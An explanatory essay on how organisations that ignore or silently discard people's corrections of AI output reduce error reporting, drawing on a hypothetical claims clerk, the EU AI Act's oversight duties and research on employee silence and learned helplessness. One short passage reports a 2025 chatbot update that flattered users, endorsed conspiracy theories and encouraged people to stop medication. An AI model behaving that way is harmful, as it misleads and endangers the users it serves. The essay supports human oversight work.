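# How ignoring human input affects people's willingness to report AI errors

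## What it means for an AI deployment to ignore human input

Organisations that use AI systems usually rely on employees who check the output, testers, customers and members of the public to report errors. Human oversight means arrangements that let people monitor an AI system and correct or stop it. In the plainest sense, an organisation ignores human input when a person's correction or warning changes nothing and nobody tells them so. Workplace researchers have long asked whether such treatment makes people stop speaking up. The same question arises for AI systems, because an organisation that learns of its model's mistakes mainly through these reports will learn of fewer if people stop making them.

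In a hypothetical case, a clerk at a health insurer handles claims after an AI model has given each treatment a billing code, which determines how much the insurer pays. She notices that the model gives home physiotherapy after an operation the code for ordinary clinic visits, which pays less. She corrects the code and adds a sentence of explanation in the comment box. The next morning the model makes the same mistake on other claims. After a month she writes to the address on the software's help page and only ever receives an automatic message thanking her for her feedback. By spring she has made the same correction about sixty times.

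Each of her corrections fixes a claim and also identifies a kind of case the model gets wrong. The insurer can keep the corrected claim and pay the patient properly, but still lose the information about the model. An override, meaning a person's decision to reject or replace what a system recommends, works as a report only if somebody looks at it.

What became of her input depends on whether the insurer used it and whether anyone told her.

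| | Someone tells the clerk | Nobody tells the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer uses her input | Visible use: the vendor retrains the model, and she learns that her corrections prompted it | Silent use: the vendor retrains the model, and she hears nothing |
| The insurer does not use her input | Explained refusal: she learns that the code will stay, and why | Silent disregard: the code stays, and she hears nothing |

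The automatic thank-you leaves her in the right-hand column, because she learns only that her report arrived, not what anyone will do about it. A "no" without a reason belongs in the left-hand column, but only just, because she knows the outcome but has no way to judge it.

Using a clerk's corrections without telling her is very different for the insurer from ignoring them, but the clerk can hardly tell which has happened. Suppose she handles forty home-physiotherapy claims a week and the model miscodes one in ten, so she sees about four errors in a typical week. The vendor then retrains the model on her corrections, which halves the error rate to about two a week. If errors fall at random, she would have seen two or fewer in more than one week out of five even before the retraining. A good week is therefore weak evidence that the model has improved, and she is still correcting the mistake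 she reported in the winter. Unless someone tells her that her corrections were used, she can reasonably guess that they were ignored.

In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla gathered data from YouTube users through a browser extension and found that YouTube's recommendation algorithm was disproportionately responsible for the videos they regretted seeing. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), YouTube responded with public statements but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm. The people who supplied the data therefore have no way of knowing whether it helped improve the product.

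### How input gets lost

The most basic way to ignore input is to provide a comment box and never read the comments. Adding a text field takes a vendor little work, but reading thousands of comments takes up someone's working week, and it may not be anyone's job. Override comments have gone unread in deployed software.

An organisation can also record overrides in a database and do nothing more with them. The log has a row for each change, with the claim number, the old code, the new code and the time. No single row looks alarming, and the pattern appears only when an analyst groups the rows and sees sixty changes from one code to another, all of them after surgery. Dai and colleagues make this grouping central to their proposal for collecting reports about AI systems, because one bad experience need not mean the system is faulty, but many similar ones may. They cite the complaint database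 of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as a scheme without it. The bureau passes each complaint to the financial company concerned, which must respond, but as far as Dai and colleagues know, the patterns across complaints have not led to further enforcement or legislation. A person can thus get an answer about her own case without the organisation learning anything general from it.

Sometimes the software overwrites the correction. Imagine that a hospital sends the insurer one more document, the model processes the claim again overnight, and its output replaces every field, including the one the clerk had changed, so the claim is wrong again. In a milder and probably more common version, the clerk's correction stays in place, but the model repeats its old recommendation on the next similar claim. Victor Yocco, a user-experience researcher at the software company ServiceNow, describes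 this pattern in UXmatters' *Learned Helplessness in AI-Assisted Work* (2026). He writes that after three or four repetitions, users conclude that the system does not learn from them and stop correcting it. He draws on his interviews with business users and gives no counts, so his article is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how often it leads users to stop correcting the system.

Many help desk ticketing systems can also close a report automatically after a set number of days without activity, even if nobody has fixed the problem. The manager's dashboard then shows a high closure rate, and the clerk may receive a notice that her problem is "resolved" just after she has corrected it again. That is arguably worse than hearing nothing, because it gives her a reason to distrust the next notice as well.

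Finally, someone may read the report, consider it carefully, decide not to act on it and never reply. This organisation has behaved far better than one that never reads its comment box, but the clerk who sent the report can't tell the difference.

Deciding against the clerk may well be correct, because people make wrong corrections too. Suppose the insurer's contract pays the clinic rate for home visits that begin more than six weeks after an operation, and the clerk has never seen that clause. Some of her overrides would then replace right codes with wrong ones, and a model retrained on them would apply her mistake to everybody's claims. A specialist interviewed for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), warned that humans do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached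 its result. Although this is an opinion and not a measurement, it is enough reason not to judge how well an organisation listens by the share of corrections it adopts.

Failing to reply therefore matters as well as failing to make the change. If the clerk is wrong and nobody tells her, she will keep miscoding claims and believing that the insurer ignores good advice. Explaining the refusal would at least address the miscoding, but we would need evidence to know whether she would also keep reporting AI errors.

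### Why oversight depends on reports

Before releasing a system, a developer can test only for failures that someone thought to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not identified the problem beforehand, and it withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues use the episode to argue that users know things about a system's failures that central testing misses, because they bring their own circumstances and expertise to it.

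OpenAI's sycophancy episode is a poor model for everyday oversight. The model's flattery affected nearly everyone and produced funny or shocking screenshots, and their spread showed OpenAI how general the problem was. An undramatic failure that affects a small group won't spread this way. If the clerk doesn't report a wrong physiotherapy code, the insurer may not learn of it unless an audit happens to sample the right claims.

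### What EU law requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, from deployers, who use them in their own work.

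Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must reach the deployer in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system. The article also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations.

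The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately.

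These duties protect the clerk's power to override and oblige the organisation to pass serious problems on, but nothing in Article 26 obliges a deployer to answer the employee who raised one. That gap may weaken the rest of the article, because a deployer often has "reason to consider" that a system is risky only after an employee has spoken up. Someone who reports a breach of the Act itself can expect more, though a wrong billing code is not in itself a breach. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces parts of the Act, runs a reporting channel for people with a professional connection to certain AI providers. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes an inbox where they can follow a report's progress. They get confirmation of receipt within seven working days and feedback on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's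 *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the products under Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and lists the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Systems on the market or in service before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

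The invented insurer would probably not have these duties. On the European Commission's *Essential Services* page of worked examples, claims management in health insurance falls outside the high-risk use that covers insurers' risk assessment and pricing. If the clerk worked for a public authority, where a similar system flags irregular applications for sickness benefit, the system would count as high-risk. The Commission published its classification guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, so these classifications could still change.

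### Voice, silence and the reporting rate

In research on speaking up at work, "voice" means telling someone with authority about a problem, concern or idea in order to change something. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014), a review of the field, applies the term to employees who volunteer such input to someone higher in the organisation. A patient or customer who tells a company that its chatbot gave bad advice is outside that definition but is doing much the same thing.

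Silence means withholding a concern or idea, so a clerk who never noticed the wrong code is not silent in this sense. In Morrison's account, people deciding whether to speak mainly consider whether it will achieve anything (efficacy) and whether it is safe. Acquiescent silence comes from the belief that speaking up is useless, and defensive silence from fear of punishment or other harm. The clerk might stop writing comments because no comment ever changed the model, or because her team leader counts overrides and thinks she is slow. Both motives show up in the data as fewer reports, but a rule against retaliation would help only with the fear, and a promise to answer every comment would do little for someone afraid of her boss.

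Even that trace is ambiguous. The reporting rate is the share of noticed errors that people report, and the number of reports depends on two other things as well:

reports = errors × share of errors noticed × reporting rate

Suppose a model makes 200 errors in a quarter, and staff notice 120 and report 60 of those, a reporting rate of 50 per cent. The next quarter they report only 30, which could happen for at least three reasons. The vendor may have halved the errors to 100, of which staff noticed 60 and reported 30, so the model has improved and the reporting rate is unchanged. The model may still make 200 errors and staff still notice 120, so the rate has fallen to 25 per cent. Or staff may have checked less carefully and noticed only 60 of the 200 errors, so the rate is still 50 per cent but oversight has got worse.

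In the UXmatters article, Yocco advises companies to track the ratio of error reports to actual errors. This ratio would distinguish the improved model (30 per cent) from the other two cases (15 per cent), but it would not show whether people see errors and keep quiet or no longer look for them. To find that out, a researcher has to learn what people noticed, for instance by asking them or by recording what they saw before they chose whether to report it.

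This raises the questions of whether silent disregard lowers people's reporting rate, and whether it still does when they are correcting an AI system. A yes to the first would not settle the second, because an employee who takes a concern to a manager is dealing with a person who can be offended, persuaded or embarrassed, while the clerk spends most of her day correcting software. Most of the evidence on disregard comes from workplaces, hospitals and public complaint services, and studies of AI systems seldom measure whether people keep reporting after being ignored.

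## Why being ignored could make people stop reporting

Reporting an error takes time, and people may be willing to spend it only while they expect something to come of it. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, turned this idea into a formula to study FixMyStreet, a British website that forwards residents' reports of potholes and broken streetlights to the local council. In their model, a person sends a report if

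P × B > C

P is the person's estimate of the chance that the report will have an effect. B is the benefit if it does, including any benefit to other people, and C is the time and effort that reporting takes. B and C should stay much the same from one report to the next, so in this model behaviour changes because people revise P after each experience.

The formula comes from a theory of voting, but it predicts turnout poorly. One vote almost never decides an election, so P is close to zero and the formula implies that hardly anyone will vote, yet millions do. It suits reporting better, because a single report can get a pothole filled.

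### How a reporter gives up

Suppose the insurance clerk has sent four reports about earlier software and two of them worked, so she starts with P = 2/4. The benefit to her of getting the billing code fixed is 10, and the effort of writing a comment is 3, in the same arbitrary units. She counts each comment that disappears as another failed report.

| Ignored comments so far | P | P × B | Does she write another? |
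|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 3.3 | Yes |
| 3 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 2.9 | No |

She stops when P falls below C/B, which is 0.3 with these invented numbers. If fixing the error were worth 50 to her, the threshold would be 0.06 and she would stop only after 30 ignored comments. Reports of small errors should therefore stop long before reports of dangerous ones, so a manager who still hears about dangerous errors can't assume that staff are reporting the small ones. A more experienced colleague, with 20 successes in 40 tries, also starts at 0.5, but at the original threshold of 0.3 it would take 27 ignored comments to stop her.

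When the clerk corrects a code, she can be nearly certain that the claim in front of her will come out right, so P is close to 1 however often the vendor ignores her. But her comments help only if somebody reads them. By this reasoning, she should stop commenting well before she stops correcting codes, unless the software overwrites her corrections.

The clerk's P also depends on what she counts as a failure. A FixMyStreet user can walk past the pothole to see whether it was fixed, but the clerk will probably record a failure even when the vendor uses her comment without telling her, which makes her P too low. If she counts this simply, an explained refusal is a failure as well. It could do less damage than silence only if she learns something from the explanation about her other reports, for instance that this code follows from a contract clause and that a different mistake would get fixed.

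Once the clerk stops commenting, her own experience can't correct her. If the vendor then hires someone to read the comments and starts acting on eight in ten, her P stays at 2/7, because she no longer sends the comments that would reveal the change. One success would bring her back (3/8 × 10 = 3.75, which is more than 3), but she has no reason to send the comment that would produce it. Denrell and March (2001) named this kind of trap the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. It catches people who are too pessimistic, since those who are too optimistic keep reporting and discover their mistake. Bad luck alone can therefore make people stop reporting. Even if the vendor acts on half of all comments at random, one clerk in eight will have her first three ignored, and with the beliefs in the table she will stop there.

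She might still hear from colleagues that things have improved, but colleagues also pass on discouragement. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) found this in interviews with 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. One woman had kept quiet because she knew someone else had already raised the matter with the boss without success. Of the 34 people who had at some point felt unable to raise a concern, 26 suggested that co-workers knew about the same problem and were also uneasy about raising it. If a whole team has stopped reporting, nobody in it has a recent success to talk about.

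### What the overseers see

Suppose staff notice 1,000 errors in a year and report 40 per cent of them, so the overseers receive 400 reports. The next year the model gets worse and staff notice 2,000 errors, but after a year of getting no response they report only 10 per cent. The overseers now receive 200 reports, half as many as before, although the number of errors that staff noticed but didn't report has tripled from 600 to 1,800.

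On a chart of incoming reports, this looks like a model that has become twice as good. Reports will fall whenever the reporting rate shrinks by a larger factor than the number of errors grows. The mistake could also reinforce itself, because a manager who thinks the model has improved may decide that nobody needs to read the comments anymore, and then even more comments will go unanswered.

### Learned helplessness

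The clerk in the table has good reasons to give up, given what she has seen. Psychologists have also studied a less reasonable kind of giving up, called learned helplessness, in which people who repeatedly find that their actions change nothing stop acting, and stay passive even where acting would work.

The idea goes back to experiments on dogs in the 1960s, which Baratta, Seligman and Maier recount in *From helplessness to controllability* (2023). Seligman and Maier gave one group of dogs electric shocks that the dogs could end by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received shocks of the same length as a paired dog in the first, but could do nothing to end them. A third group received no shocks. The researchers later put all the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a low hurdle. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks learned to escape,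 as did those that had received none, but the dogs that had lacked control did not. Since the first two groups had received the same shocks, the difference between them had to come from control.

Seligman and Maier concluded that an animal compares the chance of an outcome if it acts with the chance of the same outcome if it doesn't. When the two are equal, it has no control over the outcome. Suppose a vendor fixes 30 per cent of the wrong codes that clerks report and also 30 per cent of those that nobody reports. Fixes will follow some of a clerk's reports, which may encourage her, but reporting doesn't make a fix more likely. Strictly speaking, P in the reporting rule has to be the amount by which a report raises the chance of a fix, which here is zero.

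A clerk who updates her beliefs and one who has become helpless both stop using the comment box, but they should respond differently when circumstances change. Suppose the insurer opens a telephone line and colleagues say that the person answering it gets codes fixed. The first clerk will now think a report is more likely to lead to a fix, so she will call. The helpless clerk will not, because she applies what she learned from the comment box to the telephone line, where it doesn't hold. The review *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* describes this as a bias in which past failure interferes with an objective assessment that effort would be worthwhile.

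It is difficult to tell helplessness from sensible updating in people. In *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, Hew and Bramley had 93 people play an online game in which they moved either of two sliders to steer a third into a target zone. Players lost one point for each move and earned five for each time step in the zone. In half of the conditions, players had only weak and unpredictable influence over the third slider during three training rounds. Everyone had strong influence in the three test rounds that followed, yet players who had trained with weak influence still made fewer moves. Players' accuracy in identifying the links between the sliders did not help explain how much they acted, so a poor grasp of the game was probably not the reason. This looks like helplessness, but it could also be sensible updating, since three rounds of weak control are a fair reason to expect little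 from the fourth.

Researchers also disagree about what teaches people to give up. *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence* (Teodorescu and Erev, 2014) found that the rarity of rewards predicted giving up better than the average reward or people's sense of control did. If so, the clerk would be more likely to keep reporting if the vendor fixed one small thing every week than if it made one big repair a year. Hew and Bramley varied the size of the target zone to make rewards more or less common. They saw no significant effect on how much people acted, though they call this an imprecise test of the idea.

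Seligman and Maier have since reversed their explanation. With Baratta, they now argue that prolonged shock produces passivity by itself, and that animals can learn that they *have* control, which protects them. This protection can last, as adolescent rats that could stop their shocks resisted the effects of uncontrollable ones 56 days later, but control gave female rats no such protection. The newer theory gives less reason than the old one to expect unanswered comments in office software to make people passive, because an unanswered comment is an annoyance and nothing like a long series of shocks. The animals' passivity also wore off within two or three days, although the clerk, unlike the dogs, has the experience repeated every working day.

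Andrieu, Milhabet and colleagues argue in *Voice in the Void* (2024) that acquiescent silence is learned helplessness applied to speaking up, an idea they went on to test experimentally. In their view, a person must have tried before without result. A new clerk who never writes a comment because everyone says comments are ignored is silent because she thinks commenting is futile, but she has not learned this from experience, and one good answer might be enough to change her mind.

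### Futility and fear

Fear can stop people from reporting, just as being ignored can. In the reporting rule, it belongs in C, along with time and effort. Suppose the clerk still thinks half of her comments will work, so P × B is 5, but her team leader chose the AI system and dislikes hearing that it fails. If the risk of annoying him raises C from 3 to 6, she stops commenting before anyone has ignored her. P would then have to rise above 0.6 before she commented again.

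The people Milliken and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons for keeping quiet, including futility. Thirty per cent feared being labelled, for instance as troublemakers, 27.5 per cent feared damaging a relationship, 25 per cent thought speaking up would make no difference, and 22.5 per cent feared retaliation. People could give more than one reason, so the percentages for the different fears can't be added together. The figures also come from a small group of volunteers, many of whom were talking about awkward subjects such as an incompetent boss. Reporting a wrong billing code is less personal, so futility may well matter more there. One man at an electronics firm described something close to the clerk's situation. He and his colleagues were all frustrated with a faulty system, but "nobody in Texas is responding".

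Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to a calculation of expected gains and losses, but warn that such a calculation leaves out emotion. Frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear, so they may overestimate the danger, which would make C as unreliable as P.

People can also learn both lessons from one bad reaction. An information systems employee in the same study raised a concern about company policies and was told to shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He then became what he called a "yes man". *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of what happens after employees speak up, describes how this can spread: a manager who feels threatened rejects a suggestion, and the employee who made it loses standing with co-workers, so her P falls and her C rises after a single report.

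Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, argue that futility and fear affect different behaviours. They draw on a theory that people have one psychological system for pursuing rewards and another for avoiding harm. Speaking up is an attempt to achieve something, so it should depend mostly on perceived influence, or how far people believe their input changes the outcome. Withholding a concern is a way to avoid harm, so it should depend mostly on psychological safety, the sense that speaking up won't bring punishment or embarrassment.

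Their evidence comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, and a new six-month panel study. Across the earlier studies, how much people spoke up and how much they withheld were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.15. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, perceived influence accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in speaking up that the analysis could explain, and safety for 28 per cent. For withholding, safety accounted for 85 per cent and perceived influence for 11 per cent.

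The two behaviours are nearly independent only when researchers add them up over many issues or over time. For any single error, the clerk either reports it or doesn't. But the same clerk may report dozens of wrong codes and still say nothing about a team leader who tells people to accept the model's output. In a survey of 439 US workers reported by BusinessDay, 42 per cent said they spoke up from time to time but also withheld information when they felt they had nothing to gain.

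That answer doesn't quite fit the idea that people withhold concerns mainly from fear, since someone with nothing to gain stays silent because speaking up seems futile. Andrieu and colleagues try to reconcile the two by suggesting that when speaking up never achieves anything, the reward-seeking system gradually switches off, and the person falls silent without being afraid. If they are right, a manager who asks staff whether they are holding back concerns could miss the people who have given up, because someone who no longer thinks about changing the software may not feel she is holding anything back.

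In the panel study, how much people spoke up or withheld did not predict how influential or safe they felt later, which supports the view that the beliefs come first. This is consistent with the reporting rule, in which people revise P after seeing what a report achieved, regardless of how many they send. But the panel study observed people without changing how anyone treated them, so a third factor, such as a manager who is good at everything, could explain part of the pattern. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* takes the finding as a reason to manage the two problems separately, by telling people what became of their ideas and by protecting those who raise sensitive subjects. That advice is plausible, but Sherf and colleagues related behaviour to people's beliefs, which doesn't show whether a particular kind of reply changes those beliefs.

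### People who keep reporting, and people who go elsewhere

Some people go on reporting when they expect nothing. Theorists of voting met the same problem and added a term, D, for the satisfaction of doing one's duty. Sjoberg and colleagues left it out of their model. With it, the rule becomes

P × B + D > C

If the clerk's sense of duty is worth 1, she keeps commenting after the third ignored comment (2.9 + 1 is more than 3) and stops after the sixth. If it is worth more than 3, she keeps commenting whatever the vendor does.

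There is good reason to think D matters. In the FixMyStreet data, an estimated 11.6 per cent of users reported again without a fix to their first problem, compared with 18.2 per cent with one, so most of the repeat reporting would have happened anyway. In a meta-analysis of workplace studies, Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine (2017) found that felt responsibility was among the dominant predictors of speaking up. Duty may also explain the clerk's sixty corrections, since her job includes getting claims right but not writing to the vendor. But D may not stay fixed. A person who concludes that her employer doesn't care about the errors may feel less obliged to care herself, and in that case being ignored would reduce both terms on the left-hand side.

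Ignored people may also become louder. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving a disappointing organisation (exit) and trying to change it (voice). His idea of voice was broader than the one common in workplace research today. As Nieberle and Fladerer quote him, it covers petitions to the management in charge, appeals to a higher authority, and protests meant to mobilise public opinion. Someone whose petition to management goes unanswered can move on to the others.

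The reporting rule can cover this if each channel has its own P, B and C and people choose the channel with the largest surplus. Suppose the clerk thinks a complaint to the insurance regulator has a 60 per cent chance of getting the code fixed, but the effort and risk come to 5.5. The surplus from complaining is 0.6 × 10 − 5.5 = 0.5. At first the comment box is better, with a surplus of 2. After two ignored comments its surplus is down to 0.3, so she goes to the regulator, one comment earlier than she would otherwise have given up. The vendor sees her comments stop, as it would if she had given up, although she is now complaining more forcefully.

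She may also take the problem to a coworker or another leader. In *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013) studied how employees speak to peers and other leaders as well as to their own boss. A clerk who warns a colleague about physiotherapy codes prevents some wrong payments, but the people responsible for the model learn nothing from it.

Quitting hides errors more completely, because the person who noticed them is no longer there. A woman at an internet consulting firm told Milliken and colleagues that everybody knew about a problem but nobody spoke up, and that many people quit because they didn't think speaking up would make a difference. An employee who can't easily quit may stop using the software instead. In the UXmatters article, Yocco describes experienced users who keep a personal spreadsheet or check the AI's output against their own notes, without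 management knowing.

A falling number of reports to the vendor is weak evidence that people have given up, since they may be reporting errors elsewhere. A study would need to follow the same people across several channels and over a long enough period, because someone who hears nothing may at first assume that her message got lost and send it again. In the first week, being ignored could even increase the number of reports.

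### The argument that AI tools teach helplessness

Yocco argues that AI tools produce this resignation. He blames corrections that the system doesn't retain, reports that get no visible response, and systems whose priorities users can't adjust. Together, he says, these teach people that they can't influence the system. Users then almost stop overriding the AI, although it has not become more accurate, and they stop requesting new features, while adoption still looks healthy on the company's dashboard.

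In his interviews he listens for resigned phrases such as "I let it do its thing", and he asks what one thing people would change about the AI if they could. He writes that users who still feel they have influence answer immediately and in detail, while those who have given up often pause and say they don't think about it that way any more. Their response sounds more like resignation than fear, which fits what Andrieu and colleagues suggest, that futility stops people from wanting to change things.

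But besides giving no counts, Yocco doesn't say how he chose the people he interviewed, and he reports no comparison with users whose corrections did change the system. He acknowledges that satisfied users also override little and send few support tickets, but thinks they differ from disengaged users in how actively they use the tool. Yet a user who lets the AI "do its thing" might trust it, or might never have cared enough to correct it. The interviews also don't show whether the lack of interest came before or after the ignored corrections.

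Yocco's claim that people stop correcting errors, as well as reporting them, goes furthest beyond the reporting rule. A correction still fixes the case at hand, so a user who stops making corrections gives up a right answer she could have had for a few seconds' work. If that happens often, either people value those few seconds more than a right answer, or they have become helpless in something like the original sense. Yocco relies on the 1967 explanation of helplessness and doesn't discuss how the researchers who proposed it later reversed it, so the dog experiments support his argument less than he suggests. Experiments that randomly choose whose input to ignore, then give everyone another chance to give input, would provide stronger evidence.

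## Experiments in which people's suggestions are turned down

Andrieu and colleagues ran two experiments, one with 339 university students and one with 315 retail workers in the United States, to test their idea that people learn to stay silent when speaking up achieves nothing. They chose at random whose suggestions to turn down, then gave everyone a chance to offer more.

### Four topics and an optional fifth

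The students thought they were helping researchers collect ideas for improving university life. They could write up to ten suggestions on each of four topics, such as exam conditions or the welcome for new students. The instructions said an experimenter would keep only the most interesting ideas. After each topic, a loading screen imitated the time someone would need to read the suggestions, and then a message appeared. If a student had written anything, the message was chosen at random.

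The experimenters told one group each time that they had kept its suggestions and would add them to the research list. They told a second group that they had not kept its suggestions, and gave no reason. They did not tell the third group either way, and gave it only the message "For the moment, we need you to proceed on to the next topic." After the fourth topic, they asked everyone whether they would give their views on one more topic, without naming it.

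Students who had read four rejections were more likely than the others to decline. The association between group and choice (Cramér's V) was .23 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). For a yes-or-no choice, V squared is the share of the variation that the groups account for, so the messages explained about 5 per cent of the variation in students' choices. The retail workers answered similar questions about their jobs, and their V of .16 corresponds to about 3 per cent of the variation.

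Those percentages are small, but V is a poor guide to how many people changed their minds. Andrieu and colleagues don't report what share of each group declined, but for the retail workers they do publish how far each group's count departed from what chance would produce. If the groups were about equal in size, those figures imply that roughly 53 per cent of rejected workers declined the fifth topic, against 40 per cent of accepted workers and 33 per cent of those without news. The difference between 40 and 33 could easily be due to chance. The same calculation doesn't work for the students, because the departures published for them don't add up to the reported test result. Andrieu and colleagues later corrected the paper, but only to fix a citation in a table of earlier literature.

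They also counted how many suggestions people wrote on each topic:

| Average number of suggestions | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Topic 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, rejected | 2.83 | 1.79 | 2.23 | 2.08 |
| Students, no news | 2.92 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| Students, accepted | 3.18 | 2.67 | 3.11 | 3.00 |
| Retail workers, rejected | 4.58 | 4.42 | 4.35 | 4.66 |
| Retail workers, no news | 4.79 | 4.66 | 4.59 | 4.70 |
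| Retail workers, accepted | 4.98 | 4.87 | 4.64 | 4.55 |

After their first rejection, students wrote 37 per cent fewer suggestions. They wrote a few more on the third topic, which Andrieu and colleagues interpret as a possible attempt to regain control, and slightly fewer on the fourth. This interpretation may read too much into small changes, since neither of the last two topics differed significantly from the first. The comparison with students whose suggestions were accepted is somewhat firmer, because rejected students wrote significantly less on the second and fourth topics.

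The retail workers wrote about as much at the end as at the beginning, whichever message they got. Andrieu and colleagues think this was because of the pay. The workers earned £1.60 through Prolific, a recruitment platform where researchers can refuse to pay for poor work, and refusals reduce a person's chances of joining later studies. Their job was to make suggestions on the four topics, and the fifth topic was extra.

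The reporting rule predicts that the insurance clerk will likewise stop commenting before she stops correcting codes. Her manager would then see no change in the number of corrections, but the vendor would no longer receive her explanations.

### When no news is not a refusal

After the four topics, people rated from 1 to 5 how much the study had taken their opinions into account and how helpless they had felt.

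| Average score out of 5 | Students: influence | Students: helplessness | Retail workers: influence | Retail workers: helplessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1.51 | 3.88 | 2.31 | 3.57 |
| No news | 3.40 | 2.79 | 3.90 | 2.53 |
| Accepted | 3.73 | 2.73 | 4.17 | 2.29 |

People who heard nothing thought they had slightly less influence than people whose ideas the researchers had apparently accepted. The difference was statistically significant, but in both experiments it was only about 15 per cent as large as the drop in perceived influence caused by rejection.

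So a few minutes without a verdict did not have the effect of a rejection. The wording probably helped, since "for the moment" suggests that a decision is still to come. People had also been told that someone would pick out the best ideas, and, hearing nothing to the contrary, they seem to have assumed that theirs were doing fine.

Silence seems less harmless when judged by the number of suggestions students wrote. By the fourth topic, students without news were writing 2.38 suggestions, closer to the rejected students' 2.08 than to the accepted students' 3.00. Over the whole experiment, they wrote significantly fewer than accepted students and did not differ significantly from rejected students. Silence may have reduced their effort while barely changing how much influence they thought they had. Or perhaps acceptance encouraged people, and the students without news only tired as anyone would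 over four topics.

The clerk has heard nothing for months and sees the same wrong code again on new claims, whereas the students couldn't check what had become of their ideas. Research on crowdsourcing has found the opposite pattern, that no answer does more harm than a refusal, so the effect of silence probably depends on how long it lasts and what people can see for themselves. Andrieu and colleagues couldn't test this because they kept each session to about 15 minutes for ethical reasons.

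Though the helplessness scores look dramatic, they add little to the influence scores, because three of the five questions behind them ask whether suggestions affected the selection, which is almost what the influence questions ask. Someone who has just read four rejections can agree that her suggestions had no effect without being helpless more generally. Declining the fifth topic is also a sensible response to four refusals from the same researchers. To show learned helplessness, the researchers would have needed to offer the fifth topic on behalf of a different person who had a good record of accepting suggestions, and find that rejected people still declined.

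### Students who left early

Many students never reached the fifth topic. Andrieu and colleagues analysed only 86 of the 420 students the software assigned to rejection (20 per cent), 133 of the 404 assigned to acceptance (33 per cent) and 120 of the 409 assigned to no news (29 per cent). They excluded 99 students who finished but wrote nothing on the first topic. Those students were spread fairly evenly across the groups, so most of the imbalance came from people leaving.

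Students leaving after rejection could bias the result in either direction. If the most discouraged students left, those who stayed were unusually persistent, and the true effect of rejection is larger than the reported one. But the students who left may have been those who cared most about their ideas and took offence. Those who stayed would then have cared less to begin with and might have skipped an optional topic even if their ideas had not been rejected, so the true effect would be smaller than reported.

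Comparing all the students who began the study avoids this problem, because they were assigned to groups at random. Those whose suggestions were rejected were significantly less likely to complete the study, which is arguably the firmest result of the student experiment. But it is hard to interpret, because students who abandon an online survey may be annoyed or bored rather than convinced that suggestions are useless. About 80 per cent of the retail workers who began their study finished it, so dropouts could distort the result less. The smaller effect found among these workers is therefore easier to trust.

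### An experimenter in place of an employer

A student has little to fear from an unknown experimenter who dislikes her ideas about campus life, which makes it easier to study futility separately from fear. But she also had little to gain, because acceptance only put her idea on a list, and nobody promised to improve the exams. The clerk has more to gain from a corrected billing code, so she should put up with more refusals.

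Because the experimenter was supposedly keeping the most interesting ideas, a student whose ideas were rejected could also conclude that they were dull. She might then decline the fifth topic because she doubted that she had anything good to offer, rather than because she thought the researchers never listened. An error report only has to be correct, so when the clerk sees the same wrong code again, she has less reason than the students to doubt herself and more reason to doubt that anyone reads her comments.

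Andrieu and colleagues also note a limit of their work: they studied only solicited suggestions, and suggestion boxes or open-door policies might work differently. Someone who volunteers a report has already overcome any reluctance, so she may be more persistent than a student who responds to a survey invitation. She may also be more disappointed when nothing happens. The experiments don't show which matters more.

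### Being heard after the decision

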